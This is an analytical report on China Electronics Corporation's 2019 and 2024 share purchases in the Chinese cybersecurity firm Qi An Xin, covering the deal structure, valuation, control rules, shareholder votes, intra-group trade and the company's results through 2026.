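# China Electronics Corporation's 2019 investment in the cybersecurity firm Qi An Xin

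## The two companies and the 2019 purchase

In the spring of 2019 China Electronics Corporation (CEC), an electronics group wholly owned by China's central government, bought 22.59 percent of Qi An Xin, a Beijing company that sells cybersecurity products and services to government bodies and businesses. CEC bought the stake for about 3.73 billion yuan (roughly $543 million) from 360 Security Technology (360, often called Qihoo 360 in the press), the internet security company from which Qi An Xin had separated in 2016. CEC and Qi An Xin presented the deal as a partnership, which makes it a strategic investment, one in which the buyer seeks cooperation as well as a financial return. In 2024 CEC agreed to buy more shares, which would bring its combined holding to 23.1 percent, but Qi An Xin's founder, Qi Xiangdong, kept control of the company.

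### The buyer

CEC dates from May 1989. According to China Daily's *China Electronics Corporation (CEC)* (2019), an entry in a directory of central state-owned enterprises, the group had 130,000 employees and 20 affiliated companies, 14 of them listed companies under its control. It made displays, integrated circuits and other electronics, and controlled TPV Technology, the world's largest manufacturer of computer monitors. The entry already listed network security first among CEC's businesses.

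The Qi An Xin stake was a large purchase even for a group of CEC's size, costing the equivalent of nearly three quarters of its 2018 profit. CEC earned a profit of 5.1 billion yuan on revenue of 218 billion that year, according to *China SOE Invests Big in Qi An Xin* (Dou, 2019), published by the financial news service Yicai Global.

### From 360's corporate business to a separate company

Qi Xiangdong was a co-founder of 360. In June 2014 he and Shi Xiaohong set up the company that became Qi An Xin (奇安信) with 10 million yuan, eight million of it from Qi. The fullest account of what followed is in the draft prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书（申报稿）*, which the company filed in May 2020 when it applied to list its shares. The two men owned the new firm on paper, but 360 controlled it by contract, without holding its shares, and ran its own corporate security work through it.

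In December 2015 Qi and Zhou Hongyi, who controlled 360, signed a framework agreement to split off the corporate business. By March 2016 the control contracts had ended, and a 360 subsidiary, Beijing Qihoo Technology, took a shareholding in its own name. That September Qi and a partnership he controlled finished putting new capital into the company, and he took control of it. At the start of 2017, 360 still held 33.75 percent of the shares.

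The business kept using the 360 name after control of it had changed. In 2017 the shareholders moved their holdings into a parent company, which took the name 360 Enterprise Security in 2018, and investors bought into the business through that parent. In December 2018 Qi An Xin absorbed the parent, and all the shareholders then held their shares in Qi An Xin directly. Dou noted that Qi had left 360 by the time of the sale to CEC.

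When CEC invested, Qi An Xin was growing fast but losing money. Its revenue rose from 821 million yuan in 2017 to 1.82 billion in 2018 and 3.15 billion in 2019, while its net loss attributable to shareholders was 630 million, 872 million and 495 million yuan in the same years. It sold protection for office computers, firewalls, vulnerability scanners and tools for checking source code, as well as security services. Its end customers were mainly government departments, the police and courts, the armed forces, energy companies, banks and other financial firms, schools, hospitals and telecommunications operators. One subsidiary, 网神, brought in 89 percent of 2019 revenue and held the qualifications for defence and classified work.

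*Qi An Xin Group partner with China Electronics Corp* (Ouyang, 2019) reports the company's claim that it had served 90 percent of the enterprises directly under the central government, central government departments and large banks. This is a sales claim, and it doesn't show how much each customer bought. The mix of customers is better documented and shows that the firm depended heavily on sales to the state. The state also owned part of the firm before CEC invested, through Beijing Financial Street Capital Operation Center, a state-owned investor from the capital's Xicheng district that held 4.12 percent.

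### The sale

On 12 April 2019, the company 360 said it planned to sell its stake in Qi An Xin. Dou reported that Zhou Hongyi explained the decision as a way to guarantee Qi An Xin's independence and prepare it for a stock market listing.

The sale followed within three weeks. Qi An Xin's shareholders approved the transfer and the parties signed the contract on 29 April, and the Beijing authorities registered the change on 30 April. The direct seller was Beijing Qihoo Technology, which the listed 360 company wholly owned through another subsidiary. It sold its entire 22.5856 percent stake to Mingluo Investment (明洛投资), a limited partnership registered in Ningbo. The deal was already complete when Qi An Xin and CEC made their announcement on 10 May.

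CEC's name does not appear on the share register because it invested through Mingluo, a limited partnership. In such a partnership, one partner manages the business and the others mainly supply money. At the time of the May 2020 prospectus, 99.9 percent of Mingluo's capital came from Zhongdian Jintou (中电金投), CEC's investment company, and 0.1 percent from a small firm, Ningbo Qifei. The two partners were the same four years later. In its *奇安信科技集团股份有限公司详式权益变动报告书* (2024), a disclosure of a further share purchase, Zhongdian Jintou reported that it was wholly owned by CEC and held 95 percent of Ningbo Qifei, which managed the partnership. It reported that CEC was therefore Mingluo's ultimate controller.

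CEC's connection to Mingluo on the day of the sale, 29 April 2019, is less well documented. Mingluo was established on 10 January 2018, more than a year before Zhongdian Jintou's business term began on 15 February 2019, so somebody else must have set up the partnership. The two available lists of partners date from 2020 and 2024. The evidence that CEC was behind Mingluo at the time of the purchase is the announcement eleven days later, which identified CEC as the buyer. There is no particular reason to doubt it. Mingluo's capital of 3,731,145,614 yuan matches the purchase price, and in 2024 the partnership had no other investments, so it appears to exist only to hold the Qi An Xin shares.

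### Where the money went

Dou described CEC as replacing 360 as the second-largest shareholder, behind Qi Xiangdong, who held 27.7 percent. The word "replacing" matters because an investor's money goes to the selling shareholder if it buys existing shares and to the company if it buys new ones.

In a funding round, a company issues new shares and keeps the cash. This raises its registered capital, the nominal sum that a Chinese company records with the authorities and divides among its owners, and lowers the percentage held by any owner who does not take part. From August 2017 to December 2018, 360 held the same 33.75 million yuan of Qi An Xin's registered capital, but its share fell from 33.75 percent to 22.59 percent because other investors put in new money and assets. They invested 4.25 billion yuan in cash over four rounds, and in one further round Beijing Financial Street Capital Operation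 Center contributed a stake in another company instead of cash.

The April 2019 transfer appears to have been a sale by an existing shareholder, in which the company issues no new equity and receives no money. Qi An Xin's registered capital was 149.4 million yuan both before and after the transfer, and Qi Xiangdong's percentage stake was unchanged to four decimal places. Mingluo took over 360's holding unchanged, and the contract price was payable to Beijing Qihoo Technology, so none of the 3.73 billion yuan was new capital for Qi An Xin. Describing the deal as CEC "investing in" Qi An Xin is reasonable in ordinary usage, but it can wrongly suggest that a state group financed the company's growth through this transaction.

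### The listing

Qi An Xin raised money of its own soon afterwards. At the time of the May 2019 announcement, according to Dou, the company was going to apply that month for a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. The board opened in 2019 and admits firms that are not yet profitable, which was essential for Qi An Xin because it was losing money.

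In May 2019, Qi An Xin converted from a limited liability company into a joint-stock company, the form that a listing in Shanghai requires, and received its new business licence on 31 May. Mingluo's holding became 121,962,240 shares out of 540 million. In September 2019, thirteen investors bought new shares for 1.5 billion yuan. Qi An Xin filed its prospectus on 11 May 2020 and sought 4.5 billion yuan, as reported in Caixin's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm Seeks to Raise $634 Million in STAR Market IPO* (2020).

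The securities regulator approved the offering on 6 July 2020 and trading began on 22 July, according to the supervision report for 2023 by 中信建投证券 (2024), the securities firm that sponsored the listing. Qi An Xin sold 101,941,579 new shares at 56.10 yuan each. 中信建投证券 (2024) put the gross proceeds at 5.72 billion yuan, or about 5.41 billion after costs. Qi An Xin received a good deal more from the offering than CEC had paid 360, all of it in exchange for new shares.

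### What the price implied

The exact price was 3,731,145,614 yuan. Press reports round it to 3.73 or 3.7 billion; the 3.75 billion that sometimes appears is a loose rounding. Yicai's $543.4 million is the better dollar figure. It converts the rounded 3.7 billion at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar, close to the rate at the time. Ouyang, writing for China Daily, gave $578 million, which implies a rate of about 6.45.

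Dividing the price by the stake gives the value that the deal put on the whole company:

3.731 billion ÷ 0.225856 ≈ 16.52 billion yuan

That is noticeably less than investors had just paid. In January 2019 Qi An Xin announced a funding round of 900 million yuan at a valuation that Ouyang reported as more than 20 billion. The prospectus lists the same round under December 2018, when the parties signed and registered it. Investors paid 900 million yuan for 4.3584 percent, which values the whole company at 20.65 billion. The table shows valuations calculated the same way for the deals before and after CEC's purchase, using figures from 奇安信 and, for the listing, from 中信建投证券.

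| Date | Transaction | Paid (yuan) | Recipient | Implied value of the company (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | New shares, 14 investors | 1.25 billion | Qi An Xin's then parent | 18.75 billion |
| December 2018 | New shares, 12 investors | 0.90 billion | Qi An Xin | 20.65 billion |
| April 2019 | Existing shares, 360 to Mingluo | 3.73 billion | 360's subsidiary | 16.52 billion |
| September 2019 | New shares, 13 investors | 1.50 billion | Qi An Xin | 23.0 billion |
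| July 2020 | New shares, public offering | 5.72 billion | Qi An Xin | 38.1 billion |

CEC paid a lower price than the investors who came just before and just after it. It paid about 30.6 yuan per share, counting the shares that Mingluo held after the May 2019 conversion. The September 2019 investors paid 39.8 yuan, and buyers in the public offering paid 56.1 yuan.

According to Qi An Xin's prospectus, the two sides negotiated the 16.52 billion yuan valuation using an appraisal prepared for 360's proposed sale as their reference. The appraisal firm had valued the company at 16.478 billion yuan as of 31 December 2018, using the income method, which estimates future earnings and converts them into a present value. At that valuation, the stake would have cost 3.722 billion yuan. CEC paid about 9.5 million yuan more, a difference of a quarter of one percent.

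The parties appear instead to have taken the 20.65 billion yuan valuation from the latest funding round, in December, and discounted it by 20 percent, with an appraisal that came out close enough to support the result. The discount gives a valuation of exactly 16.52 billion yuan, and the price equals 360's share of that amount to the yuan, which would be an odd coincidence otherwise. This is an inference from arithmetic, however, and the prospectus's account of the transfer mentions no such discount.

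There is no documented reason for the gap between the appraisal and the funding round, although both valued the same company at the end of the same month. One possible explanation is that investors in a funding round often pay for contractual protections that a buyer of existing shares may not get. Another is that 360 had announced its exit seventeen days before it signed, which probably weakened its bargaining position. A stake of more than a fifth of a company can command a premium because it brings influence that a small holding lacks, but no such premium is visible in the price CEC paid.

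## A large stake without control, 2019 to 2026

CEC became the largest single shareholder in Qi An Xin without gaining control of it. At the end of 2025, CEC's investment company, Zhongdian Jintou, held 23.19 percent of the shares, and Qi Xiangdong held 21.92 percent in his own name. Qi still chaired the board and controlled more votes, because Chinese rules count the holdings of allied shareholders together. Under those rules, control also depends on who can direct a company as well as who owns most of it.

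### How Chinese rules define control

The largest shareholder is whoever has the most shares on the register, and this carries no special powers. Under China's Company Law, a controlling shareholder either owns more than half of the shares or has enough votes to have a major influence on shareholders' meeting decisions. An actual controller is someone who can direct the company's conduct through investments, agreements or other arrangements. The same person can be both the controlling shareholder and the actual controller. If CEC controlled Qi An Xin, Zhongdian Jintou would be the controlling shareholder and CEC, as its owner, would be the actual controller.

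The takeover rules for listed companies turn these definitions into tests. An investor has control if it owns more than 50 percent of the shares, commands more than 30 percent of the votes, can choose more than half of the board, or has enough votes to exert a major influence on shareholders' decisions. The "major influence" test is vague, and two large shareholders in the same company could both claim to meet it.

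Shareholders act in concert when they combine their votes by agreement or other arrangement. Under the rules, they are presumed to do so when one controls the other or the same owner controls both, and regulators then count their shares as one holding. CEC controlled both Zhongdian Jintou and Mingluo, the partnership that bought the 2019 stake, so the two acted in concert.

In August 2024 the company identified Qi as its controlling shareholder and actual controller. According to 奇安信's *关于中电金投增持公司股份暨持股5%以上股东协议转让公司股份的权益变动的提示性公告* (2024), its notice of CEC's second purchase, Qi held 21.83 percent directly. Two partnerships acting in concert with him, Anyuan Chuangzhi (安源创志) and Qi'an No. 3 (奇安叁号), held 7.25 percent and 3.25 percent. Together the three held 32.33 percent, which put Qi above the 30 percent line. CEC's side was about to reach 23.10 percent, more than Qi's direct stake but about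 nine points less than his group's.

The 30 percent level also matters to buyers because an investor whose combined holding reaches it, and who wants to buy more, must normally offer to buy shares from all the other shareholders. The offer may cover all of their shares or only some, and regulators allow exemptions. The rule gives small investors a chance to sell when control of their company may change, and it makes control much more expensive to acquire. CEC could not have avoided the rule by dividing its shares between Mingluo and Zhongdian Jintou. In its August 2024 disclosure, Zhongdian Jintou reported that a combined holding of 23.10 percent did not trigger the duty to make an offer.

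### How the stake shrank and grew

CEC's percentage stake fell for five years, although it sold no shares, because Qi An Xin issued new shares to others. Mingluo's share count stayed the same.

The September 2019 funding round created about 37.7 million new shares, which reduced Mingluo's stake to about 21.1 percent. The July 2020 public offering reduced it to about 17.9 percent, and by July 2024 it was 17.80 percent. Zhongdian Jintou also held 2,021,925 shares, or 0.30 percent, in its own name, which brought CEC's total to 18.10 percent.

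| Date | What changed | Shares held for CEC | Percent of Qi An Xin |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2019 | Purchase from 360, then conversion into a joint-stock company | 121,962,240 | 22.59 |
| September 2019 | Qi An Xin issued shares to 13 investors | 121,962,240 | about 21.1 |
| July 2020 | Public offering | 121,962,240 (Mingluo only) | about 17.9 |
| July 2024 | Position before the second purchase | 123,984,165 | 18.10 |
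| End of 2024 | Position after the second purchase | 158,242,784 | 23.10 |
| End of 2025 | Zhongdian Jintou held all the shares | 158,242,784 | 23.19 |

The second purchase therefore did little more than restore the percentage that CEC had bought in 2019.

CEC's percentage stake rose slightly in 2025, although its number of shares did not change. The total number of Qi An Xin shares must therefore have fallen by nearly three million, probably because the company cancelled shares it had bought back. In the same year, Mingluo transferred its entire holding to Zhongdian Jintou, another company in CEC's group. At the end of 2024, Qi had been the largest single shareholder and Mingluo the second largest (奇安信, 2025). The transfer made Zhongdian Jintou the largest by the end of 2025.

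### The 2024 purchase

Zhongdian Jintou signed the contract on 31 July 2024, agreeing to buy 34,258,619 shares, 5.00 percent of Qi An Xin, at 22.73 yuan each, for a total of 778.7 million yuan. The seller was Qi'an No. 1 (奇安壹号), a partnership that held 5.93 percent and would keep 0.93 percent. A small company, Tianjin Xinzecheng Technology, managed the partnership, and nine individuals owned 99.9 percent of it. One of them was Wu Yunkun, the legal representative of Qi An Xin's main subsidiary. Qi An Xin did not count Qi'an No. 1 among the parties acting in concert with Qi Xiangdong, so the sale did not change his 32.33 percent.

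The buyer had to pay 10 percent of the price within ten working days of signing and the rest within five working days of the transfer being registered. The Shanghai Stock Exchange first had to confirm that the deal complied with its rules. Both sides warned in early August that the deal might not go through, but it was completed by 31 December 2024, when Zhongdian Jintou held 36,280,544 shares, the number it was due to hold under the contract.

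The main disclosed terms cover the price, payment, breach of contract and the conditions for the contract to take effect. They include no board seats or veto rights. Zhongdian Jintou also declared that it had no other contract, understanding or arrangement, signed or under negotiation, with a major effect on Qi An Xin. It kept the votes attached to its shares, although some investors give theirs up to make clear who controls a company.

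Zhongdian Jintou said that it had no plan to change Qi An Xin's main business or its directors and senior managers, and that the existing management team would stay. It also had no plans to merge or sell the company's assets, change the dividend policy or make large changes to the workforce. For the next twelve months it had no definite plan to buy more shares and no plan to sell any. Each of these statements of intention came with a proviso that later plans would go through the proper procedures.

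CEC held the same number of shares at the end of 2025 as at the end of 2024, so by the year-end figures, at least, it kept to the part about its shareholding. Qi remained in charge. 奇安信's *2025年年度报告* (2026) lists him as legal representative, the person who acts in the company's name, and reports no special governance arrangements.

### Qi Xiangdong's narrower lead

Qi's own position weakened a little in 2025, although he sold no shares. At the end of 2024, Qi An Xin still listed Qi'an No. 3 as acting in concert with him. In the summary of its 2025 annual report, the company listed only Anyuan Chuangzhi in that role and said that Qi owned part of Qi'an No. 3's capital. Qi'an No. 3 had kept all of its 22,247,460 Qi An Xin shares, now 3.26 percent of the company. The company gave no reason for the change in the summary.

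The company took the same view in April 2026, when it listed the shareholders who would have to abstain from a vote on directors' pay. The list included Qi and Anyuan Chuangzhi but not Qi'an No. 3.

Without Qi'an No. 3, Qi's side held 29.20 percent at the end of 2025, with 21.92 percent held directly and 7.28 percent through Anyuan Chuangzhi. That is just below the 30 percent of votes that would be enough by itself to establish control, and his lead over CEC had shrunk from nine percentage points to six. He can still qualify as the controller under the other tests, but that now depends more on his influence over the board and at shareholders' meetings than on the number of shares he holds.

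The 2026 filings suggest that Qi still controlled the company. He was chairman, legal representative and acting board secretary in mid-2026, according to 奇安信's *2026年半年度报告* (2026). In July the company described CEC as a shareholder that indirectly held more than 5 percent, which would be an odd description of a controller.

Outside bodies have been less consistent about whether Qi An Xin is state-owned or private. The honours it reported for 2025 included an award for central state-owned enterprises from the newspaper China Securities Journal and a place on the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce's list of exemplary private enterprises.

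### A seat on the board

CEC has had some representation on the board, though apparently not much. When the directors voted in April 2025 on dealings with CEC's companies, Jiang Juncheng abstained as an interested director and all the unrelated directors present voted in favour. Jiang also represented Mingluo's managing partner, which clearly ties him to CEC. The board had seven members both then and in July 2026.

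A single director on a board of seven can see the board's papers, question the managers and argue against a proposal, but cannot block it. With its holding, CEC could propose more candidates at a shareholders' meeting, but it would need other investors' support to elect them. In August 2024 Zhongdian Jintou said it had no plan to change the board.

### What CEC's votes can decide

CEC has more power at shareholders' meetings. Ordinary resolutions, such as approving the accounts or electing a director, need more than half of the votes present. Chinese law requires a special resolution, which needs two-thirds of the votes present, for the most serious decisions, including changes to the articles of association, increases or reductions of capital, mergers and dissolution. A shareholder with more than one-third of the votes present can therefore block these decisions.

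CEC's 23.19 percent stake is enough to block a special resolution whenever turnout is below about 69.6 percent. Many small investors do not vote, and turnout at the annual meeting on 21 May 2026 was 59.05 percent.

The two sides' votes can be calculated from the published results. The company reports the total for each resolution and, for most resolutions, a separate count for shareholders with less than 5 percent. Subtracting that count from the total gives the votes of the large holders. In 奇安信's *2025年年度股东会决议公告* (2026), the result exactly matches the holdings of Qi, Anyuan Chuangzhi and Zhongdian Jintou. The table applies this method to three votes, including one from a second meeting in July.

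| Resolution | Majority needed | Qi's side | CEC | Holders under 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority for the board to issue shares, May 2026 | Two-thirds | 49.5% of votes | 39.3% | 11.3% |
| Directors' pay, May 2026 | More than half | Abstained | 77.7% | 22.3% |
| Guarantees for a subsidiary, July 2026 | Two-thirds | 81.7% | Abstained | 18.3% |

The May vote on issuing shares was a special resolution, and CEC had enough votes to defeat it. The proposal allowed the board to sell new shares to selected investors, which could have diluted CEC's holding again, but CEC voted for it. CEC and Qi's side both supported every proposal they could vote on that day, so CEC did not use its blocking power at the meeting.

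CEC appears to have gained this veto over changes to the articles and the capital with its 2024 purchase. With its earlier 18.10 percent, it would have had about 30.7 percent of the votes at a meeting with the same turnout, less than the third it needed. The extra 5 percent of the company took it well past a third. CEC may not have bought the shares for this purpose, but the veto is useful to an investor that does not control the board.

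Qi's side had 49.5 percent of the votes present in May, about 2.2 million short of what it needed to pass an ordinary resolution if everyone else opposed it. He would usually get those votes from small shareholders, who cast 45.4 million that day, but he could not be sure of winning if CEC opposed him.

CEC's votes alone were enough to approve directors' pay. Qi and Anyuan Chuangzhi had to abstain because Qi was one of those directors. CEC held more than three-quarters of the remaining votes and cast them all in favour.

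### The July 2026 guarantee

CEC was the one to abstain at the next meeting, on 31 July 2026. The only item was a set of guarantees for Qi An Xin's main subsidiary, Wangshen (网神). One was a related-party transaction, meaning a deal between a company and its large shareholders, its managers or firms they control. Companies must disclose such deals, and shareholders with a stake in the deal may not vote on it.

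The related party was China Electronics Financial (中国电子财务), CEC's finance company, which takes deposits from businesses in the group and lends to them. 奇安信's *2026年第二次临时股东会会议资料* (2026), the papers for the meeting, set out a plan for Qi An Xin's subsidiary Wangshen to apply to the finance company for up to 1.5 billion yuan of credit for up to one year. Qi An Xin would guarantee the borrowing. The board had approved a guarantee of the same size to the same lender in April 2025.

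The resolution also covered credit of up to 4.995 billion yuan from eleven banks, so CEC's finance company accounted for less than a quarter of the total. The largest bank line was 700 million yuan, from China Merchants Bank. These figures are ceilings, and Wangshen might borrow much less.

Together the guarantees came to 6.495 billion yuan, nearly half of Qi An Xin's total assets at the end of 2025. Chinese law requires a two-thirds majority when a listed company's guarantees within a year exceed 30 percent of its assets, which is probably why the company put the matter to a special resolution.

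The papers stated that Zhongdian Jintou and any other related shareholders had to abstain. 奇安信's *2026年第二次临时股东会决议公告* (2026) confirms that CEC's shares were not counted. The company counted 243,925,978 votes, exactly the sum of the shares held by Qi and Anyuan Chuangzhi plus the 44,684,878 votes of holders under 5 percent. The resolution passed with 99.6 percent in favour overall and 98.0 percent among the small holders.

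With CEC excluded from the vote, Qi's side had 81.7 percent of the votes and could have passed the resolution alone. It could do the same for any deal with CEC's companies that went to a shareholders' vote at a similar turnout. CEC has no vote on such deals, although it can block a change to Qi An Xin's articles of association.

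## What the partnership was for and what it has produced

CEC and Qi An Xin presented the 2019 investment as the start of joint work. The best-documented results are Qi An Xin's sales to CEC companies, which brought in about an eighth of its revenue in 2024, and its use of CEC companies for financial services. There is much less evidence of joint products. When CEC bought more Qi An Xin shares in 2024, the ones it already held were worth less than it had paid for them.

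### The stated aims

According to Ouyang, Qi Xiangdong said in May 2019 that the two companies would cooperate on new technology, pool resources and build major projects. He also said that Qi An Xin would speed up work on three security response centres: one for enterprises directly under the central government, one for digital cities and one for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. Such centres typically watch customers' networks for attacks and help to contain them. Qi expected strong government support, which he thought would help make Qi An Xin the world's leading brand. CEC's chairman, Rui Xiaowu, said the deal would strengthen both companies' core capabilities in cybersecurity.

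The reasons given for the second purchase, in 2024, had more to do with the state's needs. Zhongdian Jintou said it was buying to carry out major cybersecurity projects, work on key technologies, protect national cybersecurity and strengthen CEC's position in the field. In its notice of the purchase, Qi An Xin said it expected closer strategic, business and capital ties with CEC. Neither company mentioned the three centres or set a target that outsiders could check.

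### Why buy shares?

These statements explain why the companies wanted to work together, but they don't explain why CEC needed to own part of Qi An Xin. The case for a shareholding can be reconstructed from four premises:

1. State bodies are replacing foreign chips and operating systems with Chinese ones, and they need security products built for the new systems.
2. CEC supplies such systems, with its Phytium processors and Kylin operating system, but it had no leading security vendor.
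3. Shares secure cooperation better than a contract does.
4. A state owner opens doors to state customers.

Security software often works deep inside an operating system, and a program compiled for Windows on an Intel chip will not run on Kylin and a Phytium chip, so the vendor has to rebuild and retest it. Qi An Xin does this kind of work. It reported that an industry summit in 2025 recommended its project to replace foreign technology at an unnamed ministry as a model case. The company did not say whose chips or operating system the ministry adopted, so the project is evidence of a market for adapted products but not of the partnership with CEC.

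CEC already wholly owned the China Information Security Research Institute, which Zhongdian Jintou described as a research and planning body that supported the group's security business. Judging by its investment in Qi An Xin, CEC seems to have lacked a security vendor with that company's range of products and customers.

Qi An Xin fits well with CEC's other holdings. In August 2024 CEC and its affiliates held at least 5 percent of 23 listed companies, including 40.31 percent of the computer maker China Great Wall, 34.06 percent of the chip-design software company Empyrean (华大九天) and 23 percent of the database company Dameng (达梦数据). A group assembling a full set of Chinese computing products would have an obvious use for a security company. Some of the group's companies also trade with each other. China Great Wall bought goods worth 335 million yuan from Phytium in 2025, according to 中国长城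 (2026).

The premise about shares and contracts is also an inference, and I think it is the weakest of the four.

Companies can make their products compatible without one owning shares in the other. Qi An Xin listed a 2025 partner award from Huawei's device security team and a product certification from Alibaba Cloud, and neither company is among its ten largest shareholders. Qi An Xin also has good reason to support chips and operating systems from CEC's rivals, because its customers may buy those too.

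Joint research is a plausible reason for China Electronics Corporation to have bought a stake in Qi An Xin instead of relying on contracts. It justifies the purchase only if the companies went on to do such research, and Qi An Xin's filings show little sign of that. A contract requiring a firewall to run on Kylin is easy to write, but it is much harder to write one for research with an uncertain result, such as building security functions into a processor. A shareholder gains if its partner's work succeeds, and a director on the board can follow that work closely.

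A better reply is that CEC's purchase removed 360 as a large shareholder, which no cooperation contract could have done. State customers may well have preferred a supplier that was not more than one-fifth owned by a separate internet security company, and Zhou Hongyi gave Qi An Xin's independence as a reason to sell. But 360 had already announced its exit, and another state investor could have bought the stake, so this is a stronger argument for a state buyer than for CEC in particular.

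The break with 360 also left a debt unpaid. At the end of 2025, the accounts of Qi An Xin's parent company still included 21.6 million yuan due from Beijing Qihoo Technology, the 360 subsidiary that sold the stake. Qi An Xin described the debt as related to investments and acquisitions. It was more than five years old, and the company had made provision for losing the full amount.

Qi An Xin claimed to serve 90 percent of central state-owned enterprises before CEC invested, so CEC could introduce it to few new customers of that kind. But existing customers can buy more, and CEC's companies can bring in work as contractors. Digital Guangdong, for example, builds and runs digital government systems and is listed among Qi An Xin's customers in the 2025 accounts. The trade between the two groups gives some support to the claim that CEC helps Qi An Xin win business.

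### The three centres and joint products

It is unclear whether the three centres were ever built. Qi An Xin has a nationwide emergency response team. It also used about 684 million yuan from its 2020 share offering to build a security service centre for industrial networks, which it completed in May 2023. The team and the service centre may do some of the work that Qi described in 2019, but they do not match the three centres he announced.

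There is also little record of joint products. In the summary of its 2025 annual report, Qi An Xin listed dozens of products and awards but identified none of the products as developed with CEC. There are smaller signs of contact, such as an award that CEC and a defence-industry cybersecurity alliance jointly gave Qi An Xin for its contribution to a hacking and defence contest. Qi An Xin also reported owing Kylin Software, CEC's operating system company, 4.3 million yuan at the end of 2025, up from 3.1 million a year earlier. This suggests that Qi An Xin buys from Kylin, but it does not show that the two develop products together.

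Qi An Xin's newer products include tools for securing large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Its Large Model Guard (大模型卫士) is a guardrail that screens a model's inputs and outputs. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security certified it at the enhanced level in 2025. The company also has its own security model and QAX-GPT, a system that applies such models to security work. Qi An Xin did not attribute any of these products to its partnership with CEC.

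### Trade between the two groups

Trade is easier to measure because Qi An Xin must disclose its dealings with CEC's companies. The table gives the amounts that Qi An Xin reported in April 2025, in millions of yuan.

| Type of deal | Forecast for 2024 | Actual in 2024 | Forecast for 2025 | January to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to CEC companies | 1,000 | 542.6 | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| Purchases from CEC companies | 30 | 42.9 | 50 | 11.9 |
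| Rent paid to CEC companies | 80 | 34.5 | – | – |
| Factoring and other financial services | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 0 |

Qi An Xin sold CEC's companies nearly thirteen times as much as it bought from them in 2024. Those sales made up 12.49 percent of its total, a substantial share for one group of customers, but were only a little over half of the forecast. The company said it bases its forecasts on the most business it might do, so the 1 billion yuan forecast for 2025 is an upper limit and a poor guide to likely sales.

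The sales also seem irregular. In roughly the first four months of 2025, Qi An Xin sold CEC's companies less than 1 million yuan of goods and services, by its own preliminary count. Its sales are always concentrated late in the year, but it still had total revenue of 686 million yuan in the first quarter, so the season does not explain such a small figure. A few large projects may account for most of the 2024 total. One year's sales cannot show whether trade grew because of the 2019 purchase, and some of these customers might have bought from Qi An Xin anyway.

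In the 2024 share purchase disclosure, Zhongdian Jintou declared that there had been no deals with Qi An Xin above 30 million yuan, or above 5 percent of Qi An Xin's net assets, in the previous 24 months. The declaration covered only Zhongdian Jintou and Mingluo, which are holding vehicles with no reason to buy Qi An Xin's products, and their directors and managers. It did not cover CEC's operating companies, so it is consistent with the sales in the table.

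The financial services matter because Qi An Xin's customers often pay late. In factoring, a company sells its unpaid invoices to a lender and gets most of the cash immediately. The 400 million yuan in the table includes factoring, interest and similar services, and CEC's companies accounted for all of Qi An Xin's such dealings in 2024.

In April 2025 Qi An Xin's board approved a broader three-year agreement with CEC's finance company, which Qi An Xin described as a way to carry out CEC's strategic support. The agreement allowed for up to 3 billion yuan each in credit and deposits. Loans were to cost no more overall than similar loans from commercial banks, and deposits were to earn at least as much interest. Qi An Xin agreed to give the finance company priority within these limits, though it could first compare the terms with those of outside lenders. The guarantee that shareholders approved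 in July 2026 supports borrowing from the same lender. Qi An Xin is short of cash, so this access to credit may be the most useful thing the partnership has provided.

### Qi An Xin's results

Qi An Xin's revenue doubled from 3.15 billion yuan in 2019 to 6.44 billion in 2023, when the company made a small profit. Revenue then fell by a third in a single year. The table uses figures the company published in April 2026, in billions of yuan.

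| Year | Revenue | Net profit attributable to shareholders | Net profit without one-off items | Cash flow from operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.44 | 0.07 | −0.10 | −0.78 |
| 2024 | 4.35 | −1.38 | −1.61 | −0.34 |
| 2025 | 4.39 | −1.29 | −1.53 | −0.06 |

The company's explanation has stayed much the same. In its half-year report for 2025, 奇安信 (2025) said that the economy and strained government finances had led customers to cut budgets and delay projects, while competitors pushed prices down. Customers preferred maintaining their existing systems to building new ones, which moved spending towards services with lower profit margins. The company had also prioritised cash flow, taken on business more selectively and continued to spend heavily on research.

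The accounts fit this explanation fairly well. Qi An Xin reported that its sales of security products fell by 44 percent in 2024, while sales of services rose by almost 10 percent. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell from 64.35 percent in 2023 to 50.32 percent in 2025. Unpaid bills were another problem. In 2025 the company wrote off or set aside 874 million yuan for losses on its assets, including 553 million for money that it might not collect.

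The policy of putting cash first seems to have worked. On an April 2026 call, according to Qi An Xin's record, management told investors that the company had collected 5.14 billion yuan from sales in 2025, 8 percent more than the year before, and that its cash flow was the best since the listing.

In the first half of 2026, Qi An Xin's revenue fell by 14.09 percent to 1.50 billion yuan. Its net loss narrowed from 770 million to 411 million yuan, but most of the improvement came from one-off items. Without them, the loss was 755 million yuan, compared with 770 million a year earlier.

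These results show that a state shareholder could not protect Qi An Xin when its state customers spent less, although they do not show what would have happened without CEC. A closer relationship with the state may even have increased that risk by making the company more dependent on those customers' budgets.

### CEC's return

The value of the shares that CEC bought in 2019, at about 30.6 yuan each, has varied widely. Qi An Xin's notes on staff share options give a closing price of 53.08 yuan on 19 September 2023, at which Mingluo's holding was worth 6.47 billion yuan. Less than a year later, Zhongdian Jintou paid 22.73 yuan a share. At that price the 2019 shares were worth 2.77 billion yuan, a paper loss of about 959 million yuan, or 26 percent.

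The second purchase lowered CEC's average cost. Together the two purchases cost 4.51 billion yuan for 156.2 million shares, or 28.87 yuan a share, leaving out the 2 million shares that Zhongdian Jintou already held. CEC's gain or loss on them at any later share price is therefore:

156.2 million × (share price − 28.87 yuan)

At 35 yuan a share, for example, CEC would be ahead by about 960 million yuan, and at 25 yuan it would be behind by about 600 million. The formula leaves out the interest CEC could have earned on the money. At 3 percent a year, the original 3.73 billion yuan would have earned about 0.6 billion by the time of the second purchase.

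Dividends have not made up the difference. Mingluo received no cash from its investment between 2021 and 2023, according to Zhongdian Jintou's published accounts, and Qi An Xin's board proposed no dividend for 2024 or 2025. At the end of 2025 the parent company had accumulated losses of 3.74 billion yuan and did not meet the conditions for paying a dividend.

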